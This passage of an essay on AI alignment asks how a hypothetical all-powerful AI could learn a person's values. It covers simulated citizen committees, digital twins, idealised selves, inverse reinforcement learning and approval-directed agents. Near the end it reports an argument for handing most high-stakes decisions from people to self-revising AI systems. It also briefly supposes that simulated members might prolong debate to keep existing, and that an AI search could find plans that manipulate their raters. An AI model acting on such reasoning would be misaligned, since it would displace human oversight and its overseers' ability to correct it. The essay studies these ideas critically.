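### A million steps without an error

Voting also succeeded in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), which applied it to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly. A program that answered each step once would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million to have a 50% chance of doing that.

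The system asked for several answers at each step. It was enough to use a simple version of the vote, in which the first answer to reach a set number of votes wins. If each answer has a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong, errors are independent, and an answer needs three votes to win, a wrong answer wins about once in 12 million steps. The system then has a 92% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error.

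A few steps needed many more votes than the rest, which suggested that some errors were not independent. The researchers dealt with these errors by discarding answers that showed warning signs. If the wrong move had won the vote on just one step in 100,000, the system would have made about ten mistakes, enough to ruin the attempt.

The puzzle has one right next move in each position, and a short program can compute it. Repeated votes can find that move whenever a model is more likely to give it than any other. The researchers could also check the whole solution against the rules. If ten simulated people vote to reduce Alice's grief, the sovereign has no rule to check their vote against and can't tell a correct label from a popular mistake. Splitting the work into small steps also helps less, since the right label for her grief may depend on the rest of her life.

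### Simulated citizens

In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, suggested using language models to imitate public deliberation. He wanted a way to settle questions of value that affect everyone, such as how a chatbot should answer a question about abortion. He treated fitting a machine to one person's preferences as a separate problem, but his design shows what it would take to build a committee of simulated people who plausibly resemble real ones.

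Developers first collect questions on which reasonable people disagree even when they have the same facts. They hire people from many backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, and record what they say. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind her views, because people in the same demographic group often disagree. The developers then train a language model to imitate each participant, given her background. When a new question comes up, copies of the model with different backgrounds discuss it, and a voting rule or a negotiated compromise determines the answer.

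The main reasons to simulate a committee are cost and speed. Convening a representative group of real citizens can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a chatbot might need answers to millions of questions. Leike wanted real people to keep making the important decisions and the simulation to cheaply approximate their answers to the rest.

Leike himself listed several weaknesses. The result depends heavily on how votes are counted. A simple vote tends to ignore a minority that cares strongly, while quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on the same question uses more credits than the last, gives such a minority more say. Models also pick up stereotypes from their training data, and simulating a person who learns something and changes her mind is hard. He suggested repeating the deliberation with different members to see how much the result depended on who took part. If eleven new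 members reversed the label for Alice's grief, the sovereign would know that the label was fragile, but their agreement might only reflect an error that both committees shared.

Leike considered the most meaningful test, and also the most expensive, to be whether the simulated group reached the same decisions as a real one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, built a simpler assembly and did not run that test. They wanted to change the preferences of a small language model and needed a target. Each of their questions compared two outcomes from a list of 373, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty.

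For every question, the program used census data to create ten imaginary Americans, with details such as age, job, income and state, and gave each a political party using surveys of their state. A single, larger language model played all ten. In each of two turns, the program picked one member at random to give an opinion in one to three sentences, which everyone else read. All ten then voted. On this description, at least eight members said nothing before the vote, and all of them had read the same two opinions. This is close to the arrangement in which a first speaker most reduces the independence of the other members' votes.

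The researchers kept the share of votes for each outcome as well as the winner, and it would be sensible for the sovereign to do the same. It could treat a six-to-four vote about Alice's anger as a reason to leave the anger alone, and act only on nearly unanimous votes.

Before training, the small model agreed with the assembly's majority on 41.7% of the test questions, worse than guessing between two options. After training on 12,745 questions, it agreed on 79.6% of 3,187 new ones. Mazeika and colleagues also report less political bias. These results show that a model can learn a committee's preferences well enough to predict many of its later votes, but they aren't evidence that ten real Americans would have voted the same way, since no real citizens took part.

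### How closely a model can imitate one person

A committee for Alice might include her sister, her doctor and two old friends, so the sovereign would need a model of each. Researchers call such a model a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model people's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic choices. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article.

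The table compares these twins with simpler alternatives. Accuracy is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the largest possible miss, so if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
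| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

All the models score fairly well in the accuracy column, but one that knew nothing about the person did nearly as well as one with hundreds of her answers. The correlation of about 0.2 is more informative. It means the twins captured only about 4% of the variation between people, so a twin of Alice's sister would mostly give generic advice, with a few of her opinions included.

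Peng and colleagues also found that the twins relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, and behaved more rationally than people do. On 154 of the 164 measures, the twins' answers varied less than the people's. So a committee of twins would tend to agree more than the people it imitates, and the sovereign could mistake the extra agreement for stronger evidence.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports better results. It describes twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey, tested on 183 questions whose answers the models had not seen. The best version reached 78.8% accuracy, and another had a correlation of 0.59. Both used all the available information about each person, and raw past answers gave better accuracy than a written summary of them. The test questions came from the same survey as the training answers, which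 probably made them easier to predict than the new studies. The new studies are the more relevant test for Alice's committee, because nobody will have asked her sister many questions about other people's grief.

Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe a study by Park and colleagues, who based their models on two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. They scored each model relative to how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The models scored 0.83 on a general social survey and 0.66 on economic games. Models given only demographic facts scored 0.74 on the survey. Kinzinger and Hartmann also cite a study by Binz and colleagues, which found that the later stages of training, which make a model useful as an assistant, make it behave less like people. A developer who wants realistic committee members may therefore have to avoid the models that are most pleasant to talk to.

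Models can at least give different famous people different preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, a model compared the same outcomes while playing each of several well-known politicians. The preferences it gave Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those it gave Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The researchers didn't check these preferences with the politicians themselves, and most people on Alice's committee would have left far less public writing for a model to learn from.

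### A parliament of Alices

A commenter on Dorikka's post suggests that the sovereign simulate Alice herself, instead of other people, in a situation where she has its powers, and then do what she chooses. This is attractive under Dorikka's assumptions, because Alice knows every fact and makes no errors of reasoning. But it uses her behaviour as the standard, so if she would give in to a craving she wishes she didn't have, the sovereign would give in too. An ordinary Alice would also choose badly when she had the facts wrong.

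Philosophers have tried to deal with these problems by idealising the person. In an ideal advisor theory, something is good for Alice if a fully informed and rational version of her would advise the actual Alice to pursue it. The theory relies on her advice because the two Alices have different needs. An Alice who already knows when every film starts doesn't want to look up the times, but she can still advise the actual Alice to do so.

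Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the idealised people would also understand themselves perfectly and have more self-control, and the machine would act only on the wishes that most of them shared. The same idealisation for one person is called personal CEV, and it faces four objections that the philosopher David Sobel raised against ideal advisor theories in 1994.

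Sobel's first objection was that there are too many voices. Alice's outlook changes over time, so there is an idealised Alice for every age, and these Alices may give conflicting advice. Choosing the one aged 43 would be arbitrary, and we would need an argument to show that they all agree.

One response is to put different versions of Alice in a parliament, an idea Nick Bostrom proposed for people unsure which moral theory is right. The machine would simulate many versions of her, starting from different ages and developing in different ways, and let some of them vote and make deals. A version who cares a lot about living on the coast could support another version's plans for Alice's career in return for her vote on where Alice lives.

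This gives the machine a way to combine the voices, but voting has problems of its own. Suppose three versions of Alice rank the coast, the city and the job abroad:

| Version | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice from age 30 | Coast | City | Abroad |
| Alice from age 50 | City | Abroad | Coast |
| Alice from age 70 | Abroad | Coast | City |

Two of the three versions prefer the coast to the city, two prefer the city to the job abroad, and two prefer the job abroad to the coast. Each version has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Deals between versions might break the cycle if some care more than others, but the machine would then need a common scale for how much each cares. Nobody thinks a parliament has solved the problem of comparing different people's interests, and it isn't obvious why one would work better for versions of the same person.

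Sobel's second and third objections concern the experience an ideal advisor would need. He thought Alice could judge some lives only by living them, and that living one might spoil her judgement of another. The natural solution is for the advisor to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. But suddenly remembering life as a nun may be nothing like having lived it, so the advisor might still misjudge it. The process might also drive the advisor insane. Requiring the advisor to stay sane may not help, because anyone who could survive the process might be too unlike Alice to speak for her.

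The parliament avoids the forgetting by giving each life to a different member, but no member has lived more than a few of the lives under discussion. If Sobel is right about the need for experience, the member who became a nun and the member who raised five children can each report on her own life but can't compare it with the other's. Defenders of the parliament accept this because they want a method for finding out roughly what Alice values. Such a method can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, whereas a theory of what it means for something to be good for her would have to be right in every case.

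The fourth objection is that the idealised Alice may be so used to perfection that she thinks the ordinary Alice would be better off dead. Someone might think the same of herself with a severe brain injury, because she compares that life with her present one and overlooks what is good in it. The parliament doesn't remove this danger, because if all its members are used to perfection, they may all advise death.

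Yudkowsky has answered all four objections. He thinks the number of voices is a problem only if it exceeds what the available hardware can model, and he regards Bostrom's parliament as the best proposal so far for combining them. He traces the fourth objection to people's known tendency to judge outcomes as gains or losses from their current position, and to feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. Suppose the idealised life is worth 100, ordinary life 60 and death 0. To someone at 100, ordinary life is a loss of 40, which feels like a loss of 80 or more. A machine that replaced these reactions with a consistent value for each outcome would compare ordinary life at 60 with death at 0, and would count improvements to Alice's life as the large gains they are for her. A simpler reply is that an advisor who finds ordinary life so limited should recommend raising Alice to the advisor's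 level.

Yudkowsky doubts that the best judge of a life is always someone who has lived it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea, and he doesn't want a machine to count that in heroin's favour. He would rather judge possible futures by his present values, including how much he now cares about satisfying the desires he would have in them. This keeps the addict from deciding, but it also gives less weight to a version of Alice who has learned something by living differently. The machine would have to distinguish changes like addiction from changes like learning.

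Someone also has to choose the members. If most of the lives open to Alice would drive her mad, most members chosen at random would be mad, and excluding them requires a standard of sanity. The members might also have interests of their own, and could prolong the debate to keep existing or steer Alice towards becoming more like themselves.

A detailed enough simulation of a person might be conscious. In that case, a parliament of 50 Alices is 50 people, and switching it off may be seriously wrong. Yudkowsky wants the machine to use abstract models that predict Alice's reactions without having any experiences. But he admits he doesn't know how a model could weigh conscious experiences properly without having some itself.

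### Which of these problems more computing power would solve

Dorikka gives the sovereign unlimited computing power and the ability to read minds. This removes concerns about accuracy and about cost, which is the main reason for Leike's proposal. The sovereign could model Alice's sister exactly and have the committee discuss each feeling for a thousand years. It could also repeat the discussion with every possible order of speakers to see whether the result depended on who spoke first.

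More accurate simulations make the moral problem worse. Today's digital twins resemble their originals so loosely that few people would worry about deleting one, but an exact model of Alice's sister would be the kind of simulation most likely to count as a person. If the sovereign started a fresh committee of eleven for each of 1,000 labels, it would create 11,000 such people, show each of them Alice's grief, and then delete them.

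A longer discussion may also change what the committee represents. Leike points out that people's values tend to change as they learn more and think more critically. After a thousand years the members may be much wiser about Alice, or they may care about things that would mean nothing to her. The sovereign could stop the discussion at any point, but it could not work out which point to choose just by using more computing power.

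Adding members also wouldn't remove an error they share. In a very large committee, chance hardly affects the vote, so the result measures very precisely what the chosen kind of person thinks about Alice's grief. If 60% of such people would wrongly vote to reduce it, a committee of eleven would have a majority for reducing it about 75% of the time, and a committee of a million would have one almost every time.

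Even so, the committee gives the sovereign a well-defined goal. Yudkowsky compares the task to writing a chess program. Telling the program to make good moves is useless, but once its programmers have defined winning, unlimited computing power is enough for perfect play. "Increase the right feelings" is just as unhelpful as an instruction. With the committee, a powerful machine could compute what these eleven people would decide after a month of discussion, and a weaker one could estimate it. However, a chess program that wins has done what its programmers wanted, while a sovereign that predicts the vote perfectly may still be wrong about Alice.

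## Whether human judgement can set the standard

Dorikka's complaint about both fixes is that they "bootstrap off" a human ability to tell which feelings to maximise. This could mean at least three things:

- People judge their own feelings badly, so a method built on their judgement starts from poor material.
- Developers can check the method only by asking people, who then use the same ability whose reliability is in doubt.
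- More computing power repeats people's mistakes and makes the sovereign more confident in them.

Experiments can show how often people misjudge what they feel, but they help less with checking any particular judgement. Even if people were right 99% of the time, nobody would know which 1% of their judgements were wrong.

### How well people know their own feelings

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast. According to *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people overestimate how long they will suffer after a break-up, how happy a higher income will make them and how much they will enjoy a holiday. Someone imagining a week at the beach thinks about the sunset and forgets the sunburn and the wet clothes. People also fail to anticipate how quickly they will get used to a change.

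Recent results are more mixed. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, reviewed a selection of studies from the previous few years. Of the 21 results they list for unpleasant feelings, 16 were overestimates and two were underestimates. Of the 17 for pleasant feelings, six were overestimates and six were underestimates. The rest showed either no significant error or an error in no particular direction. In one study, runners felt less nervous and frustrated about a race than they had predicted, and more confident and proud.

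Errors can also differ between groups facing the same event. Dolan (2024), in *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results*, reports that Donald Trump's supporters with especially negative beliefs about Joe Biden were an exception, feeling more strongly about the result than they had expected.

Some of the apparent error in people's predictions of their feelings may come from mismatched questions. A researcher might ask Alice how she will feel about failing an exam, and later ask how she feels in general, when she is mostly thinking about other things. As Patel and Urry explain, people predict fairly accurately when both questions ask about their feelings towards the event.

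People also seem to predict some features of a feeling better than others. *Be optimistic or be cautious?* reports that, in earlier research, people usually got the valence and the type of emotion right, but did worse on how strong it would be at first and how long it would last. Such errors would make the amounts in the weighted sum wrong. Suppose a move abroad would give Alice 6 units of excitement and 4 of loneliness, with weights of +1 and −1, so the move is worth +2. If she expects 7 units of loneliness, she will score the move at −1 and stay at home. If she had exaggerated both feelings by the same proportion, her decision would not have changed.

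Choice-blindness experiments test whether people know what they have just chosen. A researcher secretly swaps a person's choice for the option she rejected, then asks her to explain it. In the first such study, in 2005, students chose the more attractive of two faces, and a researcher used a magician's trick to hand them the other photograph. According to the textbook chapter *Thinking and Intelligence*, the 120 students immediately noticed only 13% of the swaps. In roughly another 10%, they gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down and only later mentioned some suspicion.

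Later studies found similar rates of immediate detection, but much higher rates by the end. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the test on computers with 32 people in Singapore, and *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* tested 119 people on decisions about identifying someone.

| Study | Swaps reported at once | Reported by the end |
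|---|---|---|
| Attractive faces, 2005 | 13% | About 23% of swaps |
| Faces, in Singapore | 16.9% | At least one swap by 75% of people |
| Identification decisions | 18.9% | 60.9% of swaps |

People may therefore notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring pupils, which widen when something surprises a person. In two experiments with 64 people in total, the computer swapped the chosen picture for the rejected one in eight of 30 trials. Pupils widened after the swaps whether or not people reported them, and many people said afterwards that they had noticed swaps they hadn't mentioned. The questionnaire listed possible reasons for staying silent, including thinking they had pressed the wrong key and assuming the swap was part of the experiment.

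Grassi and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence of unreported detection. It considerably weakens the original interpretation, though a person's pupils might respond to an unexpected picture without the person realising what was wrong. Some comparisons also included few people, and the participants gave their later reports after learning about the trick.

The distinction matters more to Dorikka's sovereign than to an ordinary developer. A sovereign that reads Alice's mind would see that she had noticed the swap, but a developer who collected her explanations would record false reasons either way. Because Alice knows the future, she also wouldn't mispredict her own feelings, though the ordinary people who label a data set still could. None of these experiments measures how often people are wrong about which feelings to increase. To measure that, researchers would need an answer key,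 which they would have to write using human judgement.

### Checking judgement with more judgement

How much a check adds depends on whether it could have come out differently. Suppose the sovereign is 90% sure that it should leave Alice's grief alone, and a human reviewer who is right 90% of the time agrees. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the sovereign's, the agreement raises the probability to 98.8%, by Bayes's rule:

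(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.988

If the reviewer makes exactly the same mistakes as the sovereign, she agrees whether the answer is right or wrong, so the probability stays at 90%. If she repeats the sovereign's answer half the time and judges independently the other half, it rises to about 94%. The worry about checking is therefore strongest when the reviewers resemble the people whose judgements trained the machine, as they usually do.

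Extra computing power has a similar limit. Suppose the right weight on some feeling is 5, but simulated people give it 7 on average, and their answers vary with a standard deviation of 3. With four answers, the sovereign's 95% confidence interval for the weight runs from about 4.1 to 9.9, which includes 5. With 900 answers, the interval narrows to between 6.8 and 7.2, so the sovereign is much more confident in a range that excludes 5.

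But computing power corrects some mistakes. A simulated Alice with more time would probably remember the sunburn, and a machine could look up how thousands of earlier holidaymakers felt. Dorikka's complaint does apply to mistakes that longer thought wouldn't correct, such as a settled belief that grief is something to get over. Working out which mistakes those are also requires judgement.

### Letting Alice choose

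The replies under *How do humans assign utilities to world states?* mostly try to avoid judging feelings one by one. The most direct is the suggestion, mentioned in the previous section, that the sovereign simulate Alice as if she had its powers and copy her choice. According to the reply, this removes both of Dorikka's difficulties, because Alice picks a whole worldline and the sovereign never has to assign a sign or a weight to her grief.

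Alice still has to pick a worldline, however. She knows exactly how much she would grieve in each one, but she may wonder whether that grief counts against it. Under the proposal, she faces the question that the sovereign couldn't answer, though she may be better placed to answer it.

It is also unclear whether her choice would reveal a ranking she already had or create one. Suppose she prefers whichever of two worlds is better on more of these three feelings:

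| World | Calm | Joy | Pride |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

World A beats world B on calm and joy, B beats C on calm and pride, and C beats A on joy and pride. Alice's final choice depends on the order in which she compares them. If she compares A with B and then the winner with C, she ends up with C. If she starts with B and C, she ends up with A, and if she starts with C and A, she ends up with B. Knowing everything doesn't help her, because she has made no mistake about any of the worlds.

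The sovereign could check for this problem by running the simulation many times and changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the worlds. If she always chose the same world, that would be good evidence that she had a favourite before she started. Dorikka's assumption that her preferences never change doesn't guarantee this result, because preferences can be circular and still never change.

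A choice may also create a preference without circularity. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of hard choices, in which two options are "on a par" when neither is better and more facts would not settle the matter. The person has to commit to one, and her commitment makes it the one worth choosing. A small pay rise for lawyers should decide the matter if Alice is merely indifferent between law and botany, but it may leave her as torn as before if the two are on a par.

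If Chang is right, the simulated Alice chooses botany by committing herself to it. A sovereign that copies her choice then makes the actual Alice a botanist, though the actual Alice has made no such commitment. A second simulation might have chosen law without either being mistaken. The sovereign could put the question to the actual Alice instead, but it planned to learn her preference before acting.

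*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the related argument that, in ordinary decisions, people construct many preferences from their reasons and values when they need them, rather than recalling ones they already have. On this view, Alice's choice is still evidence about her, but what can be inferred from it depends partly on how the sovereign sets up the choice.

### Inferring her goals from her behaviour

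In another reply, a commenter recommends inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's utility function from their decisions. A machine with the right function could pursue Alice's goals better than she does, by thinking faster or predicting more accurately. The commenter adds that the method must start with sensible assumptions about her goals, and that it would reveal little about the goals of someone who decided at random.

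Dorikka's assumptions remove several of the usual difficulties. Alice never misreads a label or overlooks a consequence, and the sovereign has enough computing power to fit any model it likes. But the method still needs an account of when she acts against her own preferences. A common one, Boltzmann rationality, makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

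Here P(c) is the probability of choice c, E[U(c)] is its expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β at 1, this is the formula the video models used, and the person picks an option that is better by one unit 73% of the time. She picks it 95% of the time when β is 3, and chooses at random when β is 0.

In this model, a person's mistakes are always rarer than her good choices. If Alice takes a drug on nine evenings out of ten and wishes she didn't, the model implies that she prefers taking it, by 2.2 units of utility when β is 1. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that human errors are often systematic. Developers could add known biases to the model, but they may miss important ones. They could also try to learn her biases and preferences together, but this requires some prior idea of what counts as a bias.

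The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that this difficulty would remain with unlimited data. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable approximation of what she wants. Christiano regards even this problem as wide open.

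Accuracy then stops being a useful goal. A perfect model of Alice's behaviour predicts that she will take the drug on nine evenings out of ten, and a machine that follows it can do no better than imitate her. To improve on her choices, the machine needs to separate her mistakes from the rest of her behaviour. More accurate predictions don't help, because they reproduce the mistakes too. Christiano therefore thinks that the model of her mistakes is the main part of the problem, and that writing one may be as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour fits any set of values supports his pessimism.

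He allows that simple error models work well enough in narrow areas, such as driving from one place to another, but they probably wouldn't work for designing a city or running a company. Advances in cognitive science might help, but he thinks they are more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

The sovereign can read Alice's mind, so it has more than a table of her behaviour. It could see that she had resolved not to take the drug and took it because she was tired. That would explain her choice, but it wouldn't settle whether the resolution or the choice expressed what she wanted.

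### Judging actions instead of worlds

Another reply is that people are much better at choosing actions than at evaluating entire worlds. It refers to approval-directed agents, an idea Christiano set out in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a person would rate each available action if she considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating, rather than pursuing an outcome she specified in advance.

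This has advantages for an ordinary Alice. She can judge whether the machine should phone her sister without ranking every possible history of the universe. If she is tired and rates carelessly, the machine will probably perform poorly, whereas a machine with slightly wrong goals might work against her and hide it. She can also change the standard later by approving of a wiser person doing the rating. But the machine acts well only as far as she can recognise good actions, so if it plays chess for her, it makes the moves she thinks are good.

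Most of these advantages disappear under Dorikka's assumptions. Once Alice knows that phoning her sister leads to a particular future, rating the call means rating that future. The same commenter notes that consistent judgements about actions imply consistent judgements about outcomes, and says that the idea is far from solving the whole problem.

Approval also brings back the problem of weights when the machine is uncertain. In Christiano's example, a machine must choose between driving across a bridge and taking a detour. It estimates a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and assumes that the human rating its actions knows for certain whether it will. If she gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the machine drives across. If she instead gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, the expected rating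 of crossing is still 0.99, but the machine takes the detour. To give such ratings, she has to know how much worse a collapse is than a delay.

A powerful search might also find an action whose description would manipulate the person rating it. Readers of Christiano's essay raised this objection, imagining a simulated human who reads descriptions of every possible plan until one brainwashes him. One answer is to have the human rate small steps instead of long plans and, with help from other machines, stay more capable than whatever suggests the actions. The system's safety then depends partly on the human's ability, so its designers need to know how far they can rely on that ability.

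### Treating utility as only a model

The bluntest reply is that people don't assign utilities to worlds; they make choices, and utility is a language for describing those choices. On this account, circular preferences appear because a model reduces many dimensions of preference to one number, so they don't show that people are irrational. Another commenter adds that utility works best where such a number already exists, as with money.

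This removes one source of confusion, since the sovereign no longer has to search for a hidden quantity in Alice's head. But having many dimensions doesn't by itself create contradictions. Alice could care about twenty things and still rank every world consistently, in which case a utility function would represent her ranking perfectly. Contradictions appear when she has no consistent ranking, as happened when she compared worlds by counting the feelings on which each was better.

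The sovereign also still has to bring about one worldline rather than another. Choosing the language for Alice's preferences doesn't settle what it should do when that language gives no answer.

### Choosing a way to idealise Alice

The sovereign could also idealise Alice's judgement, as ideal advisor theories do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined a strong version, which he calls idealising subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable relative to Alice if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. On this view, her idealised approval makes the thing valuable relative to her, rather than helping her discover that it is valuable.

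The view explains how a person can be wrong about her own values. One of Carlsmith's characters wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a simple robot with no experiences. Another is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend. Both would probably feel differently if they knew more.

The difficulty is to say which process of idealisation counts. Engineers could write the goal "make paperclips" in one place in a robot's program, then make the robot cleverer and check that the goal hadn't changed. A person's values, beliefs and habits are too tangled for that. On Carlsmith's account, the idealisation has to turn this tangle into a set of values, so nobody can test it by asking whether it preserved the values the person had before. He imagines a novel with no false statements or logical errors that reliably turns altruists into egoists. Before reading it,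 Alice would call its effect brainwashing, but afterwards she would call it insight. He considers three ways to decide whether the idealised Alice should read it.

The process might not depend on her attitudes. The most natural candidate is giving her full information, because it would remove mistakes like the one about the puppy. But someone who knew every fact would need a mind so large that Alice might not recognise its concerns as hers. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who urges him to build something he can't understand instead of a world of happy puppies. An ant with full information would hardly be an ant, and it seems odd to let such a creature decide what the original ant values. The order in which Alice learned the facts might also affect what she ended up valuing. And if facts don't determine what a person should want, knowing all of them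 won't settle conflicts between her values. Requiring her to be calm or empathetic as well might settle some of them, but someone has to justify those requirements.

The process might instead be the one she actually favours. This seems more respectful, but she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about where to live. It also gives her views about reflection more authority than her other desires, without justification. If she has a cruel wish and also wishes she didn't, both are wishes, and the theory needs a reason for the second to take priority. Her favoured process would also be impossible to criticise. Some people would choose to stop inquiring early and stay deceived, and Carlsmith doubts that this choice should be beyond question.

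One option is to use the process Alice would favour if she were idealised, but this is circular until someone says how to idealise her. Another is to require that a person who has gone through the process approves of it. Brainwashing can pass this test, since a person turned into a paperclip maximiser may think the treatment improved her judgement. Adding more checks leads to a regress. If ten copies of Alice reflected for a thousand years, with another ten checking each step, we could still ask for a hundred copies, or for someone to check the checkers.

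Carlsmith allows that many reasonable processes might lead to similar values, and that partial agreement could be enough. Suppose 100 differently idealised Alices all reject the world with the forged letters, but 60 prefer the coast and 40 the city. The sovereign could rule out the letters with some confidence, but would still have no authoritative answer about where she should live.

If Alice has no firm values yet, it is reasonable for her to defer to idealisation, since she gains if the processes agree and loses nothing if they don't. But if she is already sure that she wants to tell the truth, deferring to an arbitrary process could mean losing something she cares about now.

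Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self can settle a person's values on her behalf. She can treat her idealised selves as advisers and trust some more than others, but she decides how much authority to give them. Even if every way of idealising her produced the same cruel person, she could still refuse to become that person. At some point she has to make choices that partly create her values, a position Carlsmith compares to existentialism. He finds this view compelling but doesn't claim to have worked it out fully. A sovereign that accepted it could compute what each of Alice's idealised selves would advise, but it could not treat the result as her decision.

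### In defence of relying on human judgement

Alice may be the only source of evidence about what she values, since her feelings, choices, words and reflections all come from her. An outside standard is easy to find but likely to be wrong. Christiano suggests that the most principled answer to what the human brain is optimising may be reproductive success, and almost nobody would want a machine to maximise that for Alice. People reject this answer using the same human judgement that Dorikka is suspicious of.

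That judgement also involves several abilities. Alice can predict a feeling, have it, remember it and decide whether she was glad to have it, and a mistake at one stage can show up at another. In research on affective forecasting, psychologists compared people's predictions of their distress with what the same people later said they felt, and found that the predictions were too high. If reports of present feelings were worthless, these experiments could not show that the predictions were wrong. The evidence against human judgement therefore depends on some human judgement being sound, and it shows that people can find at least some of their own mistakes.

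A further defence is that every belief faces the same difficulty, which Yudkowsky has discussed as recursive justification. If someone asks why I trust my reasoning, I can examine it only by using it. Yudkowsky argues that people should keep examining their methods with everything they currently know, including how well those methods have worked, instead of exempting some from question or giving up on all of them.

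Yudkowsky admits that such a check can't convince every possible mind. He imagines creatures who believe that whatever has happened most often in the past is least likely to happen again. If told that this belief has always failed them, they take that as a reason to expect it to succeed next time. They endorse their method by using that same method, as we do ours, so passing this kind of check doesn't show that a method is right. The defence shows only that relying on one's own faculties isn't a fault peculiar to the sovereign. It still matters how strict the check is. A person who asks whether her anger is fair and sometimes decides it isn't has a better check than one who always decides it is.

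Like the parliament of Alices, ordinary human judgement could help to find Alice's values without defining them. A thermometer similarly helps a doctor detect a fever without defining what a fever is, and a second thermometer can show that the first is faulty. If Alice's judgement is evidence of her values, the sovereign should expect errors, compare several sorts of evidence and avoid irreversible actions. If her judgement under certain conditions defines her values, it can't be wrong under those conditions, but the sovereign then faces Carlsmith's question about which conditions to choose. The complaint that people are unreliable makes sense only if their judgement can be wrong about something.

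Lang uses ongoing conversation to avoid relying on a single judgement. He first considers AI advisers with a fixed creed, such as Stoicism, and notes that they have their own bootstrapping problem, since Alice has little reason to choose the Stoic adviser unless she already leans towards Stoicism. A personalised adviser starts from her values, but it must decide whether to follow them as they change or hold her to her original ones. If she stops going to the gym, she may have lost her resolve or decided that fitness matters less to her. Lang would have the adviser point out the discrepancy and reason about it with her, without flattering her or deciding for her. This still uses her judgement to check her judgement, but it gives her more chances to notice a mistake.

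### Whether judgement can miss a moral truth

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On that view, Alice could reflect under any conditions she liked and still value the wrong things. The sovereign could still be right about what she prefers, which is all that Dorikka asked, but it might have a reason not to act on those preferences. For example, if she truly wanted a stranger to suffer, the sovereign could understand that wish perfectly, and acting on it would still be wrong.

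Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, sees this possibility as a reason to transfer most high-stakes decisions from people to AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog argues that these systems could become wiser, kinder and faster than people, and that they should change their values in response to moral arguments rather than preserve the values people have now.

The argument depends on how bad a moral mistake could be. For example, totalists in population ethics judge a population by its total welfare, while critical-level theorists think an extra life improves a population only if that life's welfare is above some threshold. Suppose one world has a million people, each with a welfare of 2, and another has 100,000 people, each with a welfare of 15. The totals are 2 million and 1.5 million, so a totalist prefers the larger population. With a threshold of 10, a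 critical-level theorist scores the larger population at −8 million and the smaller one at +500,000. A civilisation that confidently acted on the wrong theory could lose most of what it might have achieved, or produce an outcome worse than nothing.

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world nobody steered by moral reasoning would have less than a tenth of that. Both guesses rest on the assumption that a future with advanced technology offers enormous value to gain or lose. Someone who thinks many quite different futures would be almost equally good has less reason to give up human control.

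Before the transfer, the proposal requires the systems to show strong evidence that they have no hidden aims, hold reasonably stable preferences, remain willing to change their minds and do well on less important decisions. They should also be good at philosophy, and one suggested test is to ask professional philosophers whether the machines are better than the best humans. So human judgement still decides whether the machines are fit to replace it. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because a philosopher can follow a good argument that she couldn't have invented. But the machines would be most valuable when they reached conclusions that people reject, and those are the conclusions philosophers would find hardest to assess.

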